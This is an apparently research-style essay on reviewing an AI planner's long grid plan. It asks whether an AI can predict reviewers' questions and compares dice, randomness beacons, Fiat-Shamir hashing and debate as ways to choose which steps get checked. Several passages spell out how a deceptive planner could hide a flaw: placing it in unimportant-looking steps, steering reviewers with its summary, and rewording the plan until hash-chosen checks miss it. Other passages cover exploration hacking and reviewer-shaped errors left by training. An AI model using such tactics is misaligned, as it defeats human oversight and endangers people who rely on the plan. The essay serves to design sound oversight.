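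Commitments show why. A hiding commitment to 0 must look the same as a commitment to 1, whichever slightly imperfect random source the sender uses. If the two commitments differed for many random inputs, some such source would favour some of those inputs just enough to make the difference noticeable. The two commitments must therefore be identical for almost every random input. But then the sender can open the same commitment as 0 or as 1, so it is not binding. Later work found a partial exception to the failure of privacy. *Privacy with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis and Yao, 2015) recounts that such sources still allow a useful degree of differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics to protect the individuals behind them.

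Digital signatures can remain secure when randomness is imperfect, although Dodis and colleagues needed a stronger assumption than usual to show it. They proved without any such assumption that interactive proofs can also remain sound. Soundness requires only that cheating rarely works, not that two things look alike, and a slight bias can't make a rare event common. The failure of hiding commitments doesn't threaten the grid review, because the planner can hand over its plan openly, which takes no randomness.

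Interactive proofs can work even with sources that are far from random, but the verifier has to change the procedure. Dodis and colleagues start from a public-coin proof, which exists for any claim that has an interactive proof, by a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser. In each round, the verifier sends the prover a long enough block of output from its weak source. A function called a randomness extractor can turn the block into a nearly uniform challenge, but it also needs a short random seed, and the verifier has no perfect randomness to choose one. The prover therefore answers the challenges for every possible seed. There are few enough seeds that this takes only polynomial time. The verifier accepts if more than half of these parallel conversations would have convinced the original verifier.

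This doesn't make an engineer's ordinary questions sound. The engineer would have to feed the habits and hunches behind those questions into an extractor and ask whatever questions it produced. The theorem also requires each block to be hard to guess even for someone who knows all the other blocks. If an engineer's first question is a surprise but the next nine follow from it, those nine don't meet this condition.

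## Can an AI predict what human reviewers will ask?

Language models can already predict many of the topics that experts will raise, but they do much worse when their predictions must closely match what the experts ask. Whether that is good enough for a planner depends on how it uses the predictions. It might try to guess the exact questions and get only those steps right, which requires great accuracy. It might prepare an answer to every likely question. Or it might leave a flaw in a part of the plan that reviewers seldom ask about, which requires only a rough idea of where their questions will fall.

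The evidence comes from courtrooms, scientific peer review, psychology laboratories, software projects and research on lie detection. None of these studies involved an engineer reviewing an AI's plan, so how much their settings differ from plan review matters as much as their results.

### Supreme Court justices

The closest case is the US Supreme Court, where nine justices question lawyers aloud. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) built simulators with which lawyers could practise for these hearings. A language model received the facts of a case, the legal question, the hearing up to some point and the name of the justice who spoke next. It then had to produce what that justice would say. The test set contained 62 cases, divided into 168 sections. Each section began with a lawyer's opening statement and ran for 89 turns on average. (The main text dates the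 cases to the first half of 2024, and an appendix dates them to the 2024–2025 session.)

The researchers compared eight simulators. Five were language models working from a prompt: Llama 3.3, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. The last three also ran as agents that could search the case files and look up each justice's past votes.

Many different questions would be reasonable at any point, so a simulator can't be marked on whether it produces the justice's exact words. The researchers instead measured realism by showing pairs of statements to law students and graduate researchers, who picked the more realistic one. The Gemini agent won 55.6% of its comparisons, counting ties as half, while the justices' real statements won 41.1%. Four simulators did better than the real justices. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompts told the models to probe the lawyer's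 argument, whereas real justices also make procedural remarks, and an annotator may well prefer a probing question to a remark about logistics.

A planner would care more about coverage, meaning how many of the issues in the real hearing the simulator also raised. To measure this, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues used 30 of the sections and showed each simulator only the lawyer's opening statement. The simulator responded three times as each of the nine justices, for a total of 27 responses. One language model listed the legal issues in the real transcript, and another judged which of them the simulated questions had covered.

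Five of the eight simulators covered more than 60% of the issues when a question only had to touch on some part of an issue. When a question had to address every part, the best simulator covered 41%. In one tax case, the issue in the real exchange was whether decisions by the tax authority's appeals office are formal and binding or informal and without lasting effect. A simulated justice asked why a taxpayer could not appeal against part of such a decision. That question covered the issue under the looser standard but not under the stricter one. A lawyer who had prepared for it would have been ready for only part of the real exchange.

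Coverage also varied a great deal across hearings. The best simulator for each section covered only about half the issues in some sections and about 90% in others.

The simulators had blind spots that would distort a planner's predictions. They asked mainly one or two types of question, while the real justices spread theirs more evenly. The researchers also planted ten types of logical flaw in a lawyer's statement. The best models challenged more than 80% of the flaws for seven of the types, but every simulator struggled with misused numbers and bad samples. The simulators were also too polite, objecting less than 40% of the time when the lawyer insulted the court and less than 10% of the time when the lawyer switched to arguing for the other side. A planner with similar blind spots might underestimate how often an engineer asks about figures.

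A planner might find an engineer easier or harder to predict than a Supreme Court justice. Justices have long public records, and by the time of a hearing the written briefs have narrowed the dispute to a few issues. The engineer may have published nothing and can ask about any of 10,000 steps. But the planner wrote the plan and may have seen thousands of similar reviews in training. The models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026, but some may have seen transcripts of these hearings in training, which would inflate their scores.

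### Peer reviewers

A scientific reviewer's task is closer to the engineer's than a Supreme Court justice's is, because the reviewer reads a long technical document and looks for faults. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) tested how well language models could predict reviewers' criticisms of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The models received the pre-review versions of the papers, without the reviews.

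In the most detailed test, human reviewers had raised 178 separate issues about ten papers, and a model produced 512 possible concerns for each paper. When the model generated concerns in independent batches, it repeated itself so often that it covered only 80 of the 178 issues, or 45%. When the system rejected repeats and asked for new concerns until it had 512 different ones, coverage rose to 140 issues, or 79% (85% when serious issues were weighted more heavily).

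The model could not pick out its good guesses. A smaller pool of 256 concerns covered 79% of the issues by weight, and 32 well-chosen concerns would have covered as much. But when models had to choose the 32 without seeing the reviews, coverage was only 40% to 44%.

This is a serious problem for an author, who wants a short list of things to fix, but a minor one for a planner that only wants to prepare answers, because an AI can prepare 512 answers almost as easily as 32. The reviewers also raised 38 issues, almost four per paper, that matched none of the 512 guesses. If a planner has something to hide, reviewers may therefore still find a flaw that it never thought of.

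These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. Parsa and Rezaei had two language models judge the same 45,568 pairs of guesses and real issues, using the same match threshold. One model found 660 matches and the other found eight. The headline figures come from the model that found 660, so they are stronger evidence that models can foresee reviewers' general concerns than that the share they foresee is 79%.

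Models also emphasize different concerns than people do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three language models with human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions. The model and human reviews raised many of the same kinds of concern, such as weak experiments and unclear writing. But complaints about missing comparisons with other methods were more common in the models' reviews, while the human reviews put more emphasis on how much computation methods required. An AI planner that assumed engineers would ask the same questions it would could therefore leave a flaw in a part of the plan they check.

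In both studies, the reviewers usually read the whole paper before deciding what to criticise, whereas the engineer in the grid review has to decide which 100 steps to read. The peer-review data therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI can predict which parts of a plan a reviewer will read.

### Individual choices

Psychologists have tested prediction on a much larger scale, with simpler choices. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices in areas including gambling, memory, learning and planning. They wrote the experiments out in plain language and trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, to predict what each participant would do next. They called the resulting model Centaur and later published the work in *Nature* as *A foundation model to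 predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

In all but one comparison, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each experiment. It gave the choices people actually made an average probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These averages are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods.) On a logical reasoning task of a kind that Binz and colleagues had left out of the training data, the corresponding figures were about 19% and 15%. The extra training therefore helped even on an unfamiliar kind of task, but Centaur was still far from predicting people's choices reliably.

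Much of the criticism of Centaur is about what it explains. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of human behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating its successful predictions as a theory of the mind. These objections matter to psychology but hardly to a reviewer, because a planner that could predict an engineer's questions would be just as dangerous if its methods had nothing to do with how engineers think.

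*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes a more practical criticism, distinguishing between predicting a person's next choice and simulating the person. A model predicting the next choice can use everything the person has done so far, but a model simulating the person has to build on its own earlier guesses, so errors can accumulate. On a task where the rewards for two options switch, Centaur predicted people's choices well but simulated them poorly. On a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model did better at both. Binz and colleagues had run their own simulations on three other tasks and found that the results resembled human behaviour.

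Like the simulator, a planner that has to fix its plan before the review must predict the eleventh question without seeing the first ten. Fixing the plan early therefore makes prediction harder, as well as preventing later edits. Prediction can still help a planner hide a flaw, because the planner only has to estimate what most of the questions will be about, without simulating the review question by question.

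By July 2026, researchers were extending this approach to people reading computer programs, in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026). Reading a program resembles reviewing a plan much more than choosing between gambles does.

Other researchers have tried to build "digital twins", models that use one person's earlier answers to predict that person's answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 2,058 Americans that were about 72% accurate, or 88% relative to the participants' own consistency, since people don't always give the same answer twice. Little of such accuracy may come from knowing the individual. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with detailed personal data scored 0.748, twins with only demographic data scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Similarly, in *Large Language Models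 as Digital Twins* (2026), the models' answers to personality questionnaires often stayed close to the population average.

These results suggest that it would be much easier for a planner to predict what engineers in general do than how a particular engineer differs from the others. The few engineers with unusual habits would therefore be harder to predict than the rest.

### A rough map of attention

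An AI can learn without any of these methods that reviewers pay more attention to some parts of a document than to others. Software developers review one another's changes before adding them to a program, and they leave detailed records. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source projects in *First Come First Served*. The most popular review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Files near the top received more comments than those near the bottom, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines and other differences between files.

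More comments don't necessarily mean better checking, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review five files of about 50 lines each, without telling them that two of the files contained a planted bug. One bug was in the first file and the other in the last, with the order swapped for half the participants. Position made no difference for one bug, a missing command. For the other, an unhandled special case, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when it was in the last file. If half the reviewers would find such a bug in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. The effect appeared with only five short files, so it may well be larger in a plan with 10,000 steps, but we can't tell from this experiment.

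Reviewers don't all read code in the same order, but their habits are regular enough to predict. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises research in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to begin with the largest changes or with files connected to the author's description of the change. Eye-tracking studies also found that readers of code concentrate on particular elements, such as the line that names a function and states its inputs.

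They also give the author some control. In the grid review, the planner decides the order and length of the steps and writes the summary. If engineers tend to begin with whatever the summary mentions, the planner can use it to lead them towards the steps it got right, and then doesn't have to predict where they will look.

When reviewers have less time, it matters more which parts they check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 36% of developers reported assessing the risk of a change to decide how much attention to give it. An engineer who has time to check only 100 of a plan's 10,000 steps should probably do the same. But an AI planner can also assess risk, so it can work out which steps will look harmless.

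A planner needs to know only which steps look unimportant to make its flaw harder to find. Suppose 2,000 of the plan's 10,000 steps look important because they are expensive, come early or affect a hospital. The engineer makes 80 checks among these and 20 among the other 8,000, choosing at random within each group. Each important-looking step then has a 4% chance of being checked, and each of the others has a 0.25% chance. If the engineer chose 100 steps at random from the whole plan, every step would have a 1% chance. By putting its flaw in an unimportant-looking step, the planner makes discovery a quarter as likely as it would be if every step had the same chance of being checked.

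The same planner's best guess at the engineer's exact next question would be right only about once in 2,500 tries, which corresponds to more than 11 bits of min-entropy. Although the questions are this hard to predict, they rarely reach the flaw.

The planner can place a flaw this way only if it has some choice about where the flaw goes. A wrong relay setting has to go into a step that sets a relay, so if the engineer checks all of those steps, the planner must find another kind of flaw or give up. In a plan with 10,000 steps, it would usually have somewhere else to put one.

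The planner could also mislead reviewers without intending to. If its developers trained it on whether reviewers approved its plans, training would have corrected its mistakes mainly where reviewers looked, because mistakes elsewhere wouldn't have affected approval. The remaining errors would then tend to collect where reviewers don't look, as if the planner had put them there deliberately. A reviewer couldn't detect this by asking the planner about its intentions, because it might not intend to deceive anyone.

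An engineer who worries about this might try to choose steps without any system, but people are bad at that. In 1972, the psychologist Willem Wagenaar reviewed experiments in which people tried to produce random sequences, and found that they generally failed. The most common error was switching between the options too often. People making up a series of coin tosses, for example, avoid the long runs of heads that real coins produce quite regularly.

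If someone making up 20 coin tosses switches sides 60% of the time instead of 50%, the most likely sequence, strict alternation, is about 32 times as likely as it would be with a real coin. This reduces the min-entropy from 20 bits to about 15. An engineer who picks step numbers by instinct might similarly avoid round numbers, or steps close to one already chosen. For finding flaws, though, picking by instinct from the whole plan may still be better than relying on expert judgment alone, because it includes steps that an expert would find dull. A planner would also gain less from knowing that the engineer avoids round numbers than from knowing that the engineer never checks the last third of the plan. Drawing the steps by a truly random method would avoid the problem.

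### Prepared liars and prepared planners

Liars often try to work out what an interviewer will ask and plan their answers, as *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) explains, and planned lies are harder to detect than spontaneous ones. But liars don't know which questions will come, so some psychologists recommend that police ask suspects questions they are unlikely to expect.

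Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested this with pairs of people who had either eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only agreed to say they had. They interviewed the members of each pair separately. The liars' answers matched each other as well as the truth-tellers' did on expected questions, but less well on unexpected ones, such as where they had sat in relation to the front door. The researchers could classify up to 80% of the participants correctly by comparing each pair's answers, especially their drawings of the restaurant.

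Later results were weaker. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) had 60 students carry out an errand across a university campus. Another 60 had five minutes with the instructions and a map to prepare a false account of the same errand. Ten trained interviewers then questioned them and judged who was lying. Everyone answered five general questions, then five more that differed between the groups.

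| Last five questions | Truth-tellers believed | Liars caught | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions that the students could expect | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Unexpected questions about how they planned the errand | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Unexpected questions about places and times | 75% | 55% | 65% |

With expected questions, the interviewers caught only one liar in five. Questions about places and times seem to have helped, but each group was small, and none of the overall results was reliably better than chance. People who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected.

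Parkhouse and Ormerod describe a meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues that put accuracy at 71% for a group of methods that includes unexpected questions, against 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the 71% figure averaged two kinds of judgment. Accuracy was 78% when researchers coded the answers and classified them statistically, but only 62% when people made the judgment themselves.

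The experiment closest to plan review tested lies about intentions rather than past events. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) asked students to prepare to install a program on a university computer. Half were given ordinary presentation software, and the rest were given a virus, with the presentation software as a cover story. Before they could start, someone posing as IT staff stopped them and asked what they had intended to do, then asked less expected questions about how they had planned their presentation. The liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible than the truth-tellers', whether or not they had expected the questions.

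Bogaard and colleagues suggest one reason. A person who describes a future event has no memory of it to draw on, so an honest account may contain few details and be easy to imitate. The same is true of a grid plan, since nobody has replaced the transformers yet. An engineer's surprising question may therefore fail to make a dishonest planner sound vague, particularly as language models can produce any amount of plausible detail.

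But the engineer can check an answer against other evidence instead of judging how it sounds. The best results in the restaurant study came from comparing what two people had said independently. With a fixed plan, the engineer can similarly compare the planner's answer with what it wrote earlier, or the plan with the company's records. Surprise helps to make a liar improvise, but the engineer can't prove anything from the improvised answer unless it contradicts something.

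This is also why an honest planner can prepare answers without doing any harm. If the engineer asks what fault current the setting in step 7,312 assumes, an answer the planner worked out last week is just as true, and it will probably be clearer and save time. Lawyers use the simulated court hearings to prepare their answers, and scientists use the simulated peer reviews to repair weak experiments before anyone else sees them. A planner that anticipates questions about hospital supply and rechecks those steps before committing to the plan has improved the plan.

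Selective preparation does harm only if the engineer treats the well-prepared steps as a fair sample of the whole plan. The company can't sensibly forbid a planner to prepare, and such a rule would be very hard to enforce. But it can make selective preparation less useful by giving every part of the plan a reasonable chance of being questioned.

### Follow-up questions and different reviewers

Much of a conversation seems to follow from its subject, so a planner may be able to foresee many of a reviewer's questions. In the coverage test, the court simulators were given only the lawyer's opening statement, and most of them still touched on over 60% of the issues that came up later. No planner can list every question in advance, because people react to what they hear. An engineer who gets an odd answer about a transformer, for example, will ask about it. But a planner has an advantage over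 a lawyer's simulator, because it can plan its own answers and avoid the ones that would lead to awkward questions.

Follow-up questions also tend to stay near the question that prompted them. If the engineer never asks about relays, even a long and unpredictable discussion of transformers may not reach step 7,312. It could reach that step if a question follows a dependency. The engineer might ask where the fault current in an expensive transformer step comes from, find that a relay step uses the same figure, and then check a setting that had looked too dull to examine. To hide a flaw from this engineer, a planner would have to consider everything connected with the steps that attract attention, which is much harder than keeping the flaw out of those steps. Follow-up questions therefore offer some protection if the engineer uses them to trace figures through the plan, but not much if they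 only ask for more detail about the same step.

Reviewers also differ from one another. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that about 39% of GPT-4's comments on a set of scientific papers overlapped with those of an individual human reviewer, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. Since even human reviewers overlap so little, predicting one person's exact questions must be difficult, and the results with digital twins also suggest this.

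Differences between reviewers protect the plan only if they lead someone to check the neglected steps. Two engineers may disagree about whether the transformers or the cables deserve more attention, while both skip the relay settings near the end. If so, a planner can ignore their disagreement. A second reviewer with a different speciality would help more than one with the same training, but the planner could probably anticipate the specialities too.

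Reviewers' unpredictability still offers some protection. In the peer-review data, reviewers raised almost four issues per paper that 512 guesses did not cover, so a flaw may be caught even where the planner expects no check. An engineer can't quantify that chance because it depends on how well the planner predicts which steps will be checked. Researchers could get a first estimate with a simple experiment in which a model ranks the steps of a real plan by how likely an engineer is to check them, and they count how many of the engineer's checks fall in the bottom half.

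### Predicting a judgment and predicting a question

Some proposals for supervising AI depend on models that predict people well. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies debate between two AIs to long pieces of work that depend on human judgment. In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment. When it rejects a study, it also estimates how likely a person would be to agree, say 75%. If the opposing AI disputes the estimate, human raters judge whether to reject the study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree with it is close enough to 75%.

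The theorems assume that both AIs can predict the raters' judgments very accurately. Otherwise, an honest AI might lose an argument just because it mispredicted what the raters would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may credit the AIs with too much power, and ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

This assumption conflicts with the hope that an engineer's questions will surprise the planner, because debate needs AIs that know people well, whereas the engineer would prefer a planner that doesn't. But predicting a judgment, such as whether an engineer who reads step 7,312 would accept the relay setting, is different from predicting a question, which means knowing whether the engineer will read that step at all. In one version of the debate protocol, the first AI writes out its whole argument, the opposing AI points to a supposed mistake, and the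 verifier checks only that place. A person's habits don't affect which place is checked, so it does no harm if the first AI knows them. With a single planner, nobody else points to the mistake, so the engineer has to find it by choosing which steps to read.

An AI that could predict judgments well would still threaten the review in two ways. It could write a flaw that an engineer would accept even after reading it, which no choice of questions can prevent. It could also predict which of the 10,000 steps an engineer would consider most worth checking, since that is a judgment too, and so work out where the engineer would probably look. If AIs become as good at predicting people as the debate theorems assume, they will be able to anticipate every question except those the engineer chooses without relying on judgment.

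## Where else can unpredictable questions come from?

If the planner can predict the engineer's judgment, the engineer can use another method to choose which steps to check. The engineer can roll dice to pick 100 steps once the plan is final, calculate the choice from the plan's text, or have another AI look for mistakes and say where to check. Only the dice still work when the planner is far more capable than everyone else involved.

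### Dice in election audits

Election officials similarly need to know whether machines counted millions of ballots correctly without recounting them all by hand. In November 2026 Texas began its first risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of paper ballots. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to select the ballots, as Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. If the sample gives too little evidence that the outcome was right, officials can examine more ballots and may end up counting all of them. Texas officials say 16 states use such audits.

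Colorado has audited its elections this way since 2017. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets out the order of events for counties whose machines record how they read each ballot:

1. By the tenth day after the election, each county uploads those records, along with a list showing where it stores each ballot. It also uploads a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
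2. On the thirteenth day, officials hold a public meeting where randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die. At least 20 rolls make up the seed, the number from which the draw starts.
3. A published method turns the seed into a list of ballots.
4. An audit board with members from different parties takes those ballots out of sealed containers and reports the votes on them, and the state compares these with the machine's records.
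5. The audit continues until the evidence is strong enough or the county has counted every ballot by hand. For statewide contests, the chance of missing a wrong outcome must be at most 5%.

In 2025, counties processed ballots until 14 November and the state drew the seed on 17 November (Colorado Secretary of State, 2025). A county that wanted to falsify its records had to upload them before anyone could know which ones the audit would test, as with the locked boxes in the colouring proof. A twenty-digit seed has 10^20 possible values, or about 66 bits of min-entropy.

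Colorado selects only the ballots at random. Officials use judgment to choose which contests to audit, based on how close each one was and any cause for concern. They publish this choice on the Friday after the election, a week before the counties finish counting. An engineer who announced early that the review would focus on transformers would give the planner a similar hint about what will be checked.

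Anyone who has the seed and the list of ballots can repeat the selection. In California, the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* points observers to a public tool for doing so. This partly answers Babai and Moran's worry that a record of random questions convinces only people who trust the coin tosses. Later readers don't have to trust the people who chose the ballots, though they still have to trust the people who watched the dice.

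The grid review could easily copy this procedure. Four ten-sided dice give a number from 0000 to 9999, enough to pick one of 10,000 steps. The engineer could roll them 100 times, ignoring repeats, or roll 20 dice once and let published software pick the steps. The company would have to choose the software and the way of reading the dice before the roll. Otherwise someone could try several methods afterwards and use the one that gave the most convenient sample.

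However, auditing an election is easier than reviewing a plan. The Texas audit included a Senate race that the winner led by 12 percentage points, so only a very large number of errors could have changed the outcome, and a small sample is likely to reveal some of them. In a plan, a single wrong relay setting can black out a district, and a random sample of 100 steps out of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. Radcliffe quotes an activist who complained that "a dice roll is not an audit". He was wrong about a race with such a wide margin, but his complaint is partly valid for a plan that one bad step can ruin.

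### Who must not influence the draw

Neither the planner nor anyone who wants it to pass, such as a manager with a deadline or the company that sells the planner, must have any influence over the dice. Even a little influence makes it easier to hide flaws. Suppose 5% of the plan's steps are flawed. A fair sample of 100 steps misses all the flawed ones with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose a dishonest person rolls the last of the 20 dice and can make it land on any of its ten numbers. That person can work out which sample each number would produce and choose the one with the fewest flawed steps. The chance that at least one of the ten samples contains no flawed steps is almost 6%.

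Someone who can declare a roll invalid and demand another gains the same advantage. The company should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a valid roll, and have people with different interests do the rolling.

Dice on a table are less convenient than a computer for producing the numbers, but the planner can't reach them. It may have access to the company's network and might be able to read or change numbers that a computer produces.

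Another option is a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers. The engineer could announce on Monday that the first number published after noon on Friday will select the steps, provided that the planner hands over its final plan by Thursday. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder and NIST, the US standards institute, created one such beacon, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy).

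CURBy runs a Bell test, measuring pairs of linked particles of light at two places 110 metres apart. The pattern of results shows that the equipment isn't just reading out a prepared list. Each successful run produces 512 random bits, and *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2025) gives an error bound of 2^(−64). Nature Asia (2025) reports that 7,434 of 7,454 runs over 40 days succeeded. Since a run can fail, the engineer would also have to say in advance which number to use if it does.

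CURBy records each stage of the process publicly in a chain of hashes. A commentator quoted in Nature Asia says that to change a result unnoticed, an attacker would have to alter the measurements and the chain in several places at once.

For a plan review, who runs the beacon probably matters more than the physics, since a planner can't predict fair dice either. Neither the planner nor the company controls CURBy, and the public record shows when each number appeared. The engineer still has to trust the operators not to reveal numbers early. An engineer who doubts both the operators and the people rolling the dice can add the beacon's number to the dice number digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The result is random if either number is, as long as nobody can adjust one number after seeing the other.

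### Questions calculated from the plan's own text

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to generate unpredictable questions without dice, witnesses or even the verifier. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a student who has solved 100 homework problems and a professor who wants to mark only ten. The student first commits to all the answers. A hash function then turns this commitment into random-looking numbers, which determine which problems are marked.

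For the grid plan, the Fiat–Shamir method would work like this:

1. The planner finishes the plan, and a public program computes the hash of its full text.
2. The program uses this hash to compute 100 step numbers.
3. The engineer checks those steps.
4. Anyone with a copy of the plan can repeat the calculation and confirm that the engineer checked the right steps.

A regulator could do this a year later without trusting anyone's account of a dice roll. The method also ties the questions to one version of the plan, because changing even a comma would change the step numbers. It works only for questions that don't need to stay secret, since the planner can run the same program.

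This also gives the planner a way to cheat. Before handing over the plan, it can compute which steps the engineer will check. If the selection includes a flawed step, the planner can change "replace the transformer" to "swap out the transformer" and compute a new selection. If 5% of the steps are flawed, each wording has about a 0.6% chance of producing a selection that misses every flawed step, so the planner needs about 170 wordings on average. Choosing between two phrases in ten places gives it 1,024 versions, with about a 99.8% chance that at least one will work. A computer can try them all within seconds, and the engineer sees only a version that passes every check.

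To do this, the planner must know or suspect which steps are flawed, because otherwise it can't tell whether a selection is harmless. The method therefore works as well as dice for catching honest mistakes, but an engineer who can't rule out deception can't rely on it.

Retrying has broken real systems. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, describes software libraries that let several parties share control of a cryptocurrency key. The libraries used a weak check that a cheater could pass about once in four billion attempts. Because a hash chose the questions, the cheater could retry in private until an attempt passed. The attack would have been hard to carry out against a live verifier, because the other parties would have punished the cheater after the first failure.

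Cryptographers deal with retries by making each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed. In *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*, Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026) prove for a large class of proofs that if a cheat succeeds against a live verifier with probability κ, computing Q hashes raises that probability to at most (Q + 1) × κ. If κ is 2^(−128), a cheat who computes a trillion trillion hashes still has at most about a 1 in 340 trillion chance of success. If κ is 0.6%, the bound reaches 100% after about 170 hashes and no longer guarantees anything.

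An engineer can't easily get κ that low. If 5% of the steps are flawed, reaching 2^(−128) would take about 1,600 checks instead of 100. If only one step is flawed, the engineer would have to check almost the whole plan. Attema and colleagues give the formula for a similar case, in which a prover commits to n items, one of them bad, and must reveal l of them chosen at random. A cheating prover escapes detection with probability 1 − l/n, which is 99% for 100 steps out of 10,000. Many cryptographic proofs avoid this problem by using an encoding like the polynomials in sum-check, but a plan written in ordinary prose has no such encoding.

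The program should calculate all 100 step numbers from the plan at once. If it instead picks one step at a time, and each new choice also depends on how the planner worded its last answer, the planner can reword that answer until the next question is harmless. If half the steps in the plan were flawed, escaping all 100 questions at once would take about 2^100 wordings, but escaping them one by one would take about 200. Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same loss of security in cryptographic proofs with many rounds.

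The hash must also cover everything the planner could change. If it covers the descriptions of the steps but not the file of relay settings, the planner can see which steps the engineer will check and then correct only the settings for those steps. Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of mistake in SnarkJS, a popular tool for building cryptographic proofs, where the hash left out some of the prover's earlier messages. The mistake remained from May 2021 to May 2023, and nearly 5,400 projects were using the tool when Nguyen and colleagues wrote their paper.

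To keep the planner from rewording the plan to get favorable questions, the company can hash the plan together with a dice roll or a beacon number that appears only after the plan is final. The planner then can't tell which wording will help, but the protection comes from the dice or the beacon, so the assumptions behind using them apply again.

### A program that computes its own questions

Cryptographers used to think that a small enough κ made the Fiat–Shamir method safe for the proofs people actually use. In 1996, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved it secure on the assumption that the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness. Researchers later deliberately designed proofs for which the method fails with any real hash function.

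In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a commercial proof system from the company Polyhedra. Quanta Magazine describes how the attack works. The system proves that a program gives a certain output for an input that only the prover knows. It hashes the program so that the prover can't swap it for another, then uses further hashes to choose which parts of the program's run to inspect. The researchers wrote a malicious program that receives its own hash as the secret input. The program uses this hash to compute which parts the verifier will inspect, and arranges its run so that those parts look right. The verifier then accepts a false claim about the output.

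The attack works with any hash function, and the prover doesn't need many attempts. The researchers also showed how to hide the malicious code inside a useful program. For example, a program for marking homework could still give every student the correct mark while letting a cheat "prove" that wrong answers had received full marks.

Polyhedra quickly patched its system, and Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another defence a month later. Both changes require the program under inspection to be simpler than the hash function, so that it can't compute its own questions. Some applications may be unable to meet this requirement.

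Experts disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Ran Canetti and Yogev told Quanta Magazine that they considered the danger serious, and Yogev thought thieves could easily use the attack to steal money. Justin Thaler was more worried about ordinary bugs. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to break real systems. For the grid review, the attack matters less than rewording, which is far simpler and already defeats 100 questions taken from a hash. The attack would matter more if the plan included software and the company relied on this kind of proof to show that the software worked.

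### An opponent that looks for the flaw

Dice and hashes choose steps without using any knowledge of grids. A second AI could read all 10,000 steps, look for mistakes and tell the engineer where to check. In debate, the opponent supplies questions this way. It wins if it points to a real flaw and loses if the engineer checks that place and finds nothing wrong.

When the claim is too large to check at once, the two AIs can narrow it down. The planner divides its plan into ten parts of 1,000 steps and claims that each part is sound. The opponent disputes part 8, so the planner makes separate claims about ten blocks of 100 steps within it. After two more rounds, the opponent has led the engineer to step 7,312, the only step the engineer checks.

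The opponent doesn't need to be unpredictable. The planner may know exactly where the opponent will point, but it can only prepare a good answer by correcting step 7,312 before handing over the plan, which is what the engineer wants.

This works only if the planner makes all ten claims before the opponent disputes one of them, and can't change them afterwards. Otherwise, after the opponent chose part 8, the planner could insert a correction into part 9. It could also give a vague term whatever meaning suited its latest answer. Cross-examination, in which the opponent questions the planner about its earlier statements, can help prevent this.

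The engineer also has to be able to judge the disputed step, and the opponent has to try to expose the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) examines what a developer would need to show before relying on debate to train a safe AI. One concern is exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids certain strategies during training so that the training won't reinforce them. For instance, an opponent might never try out a good objection, in order to hide it from people. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method. In a plan review, the engineer couldn't tell whether a silent opponent was withholding an objection or had found nothing wrong.

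Buhl and colleagues cite several experiments in which debate made human or AI judges more accurate, though it did not always help when there were fewer rounds or when the judge already had more of the information.

### When neither AI can find the flaw

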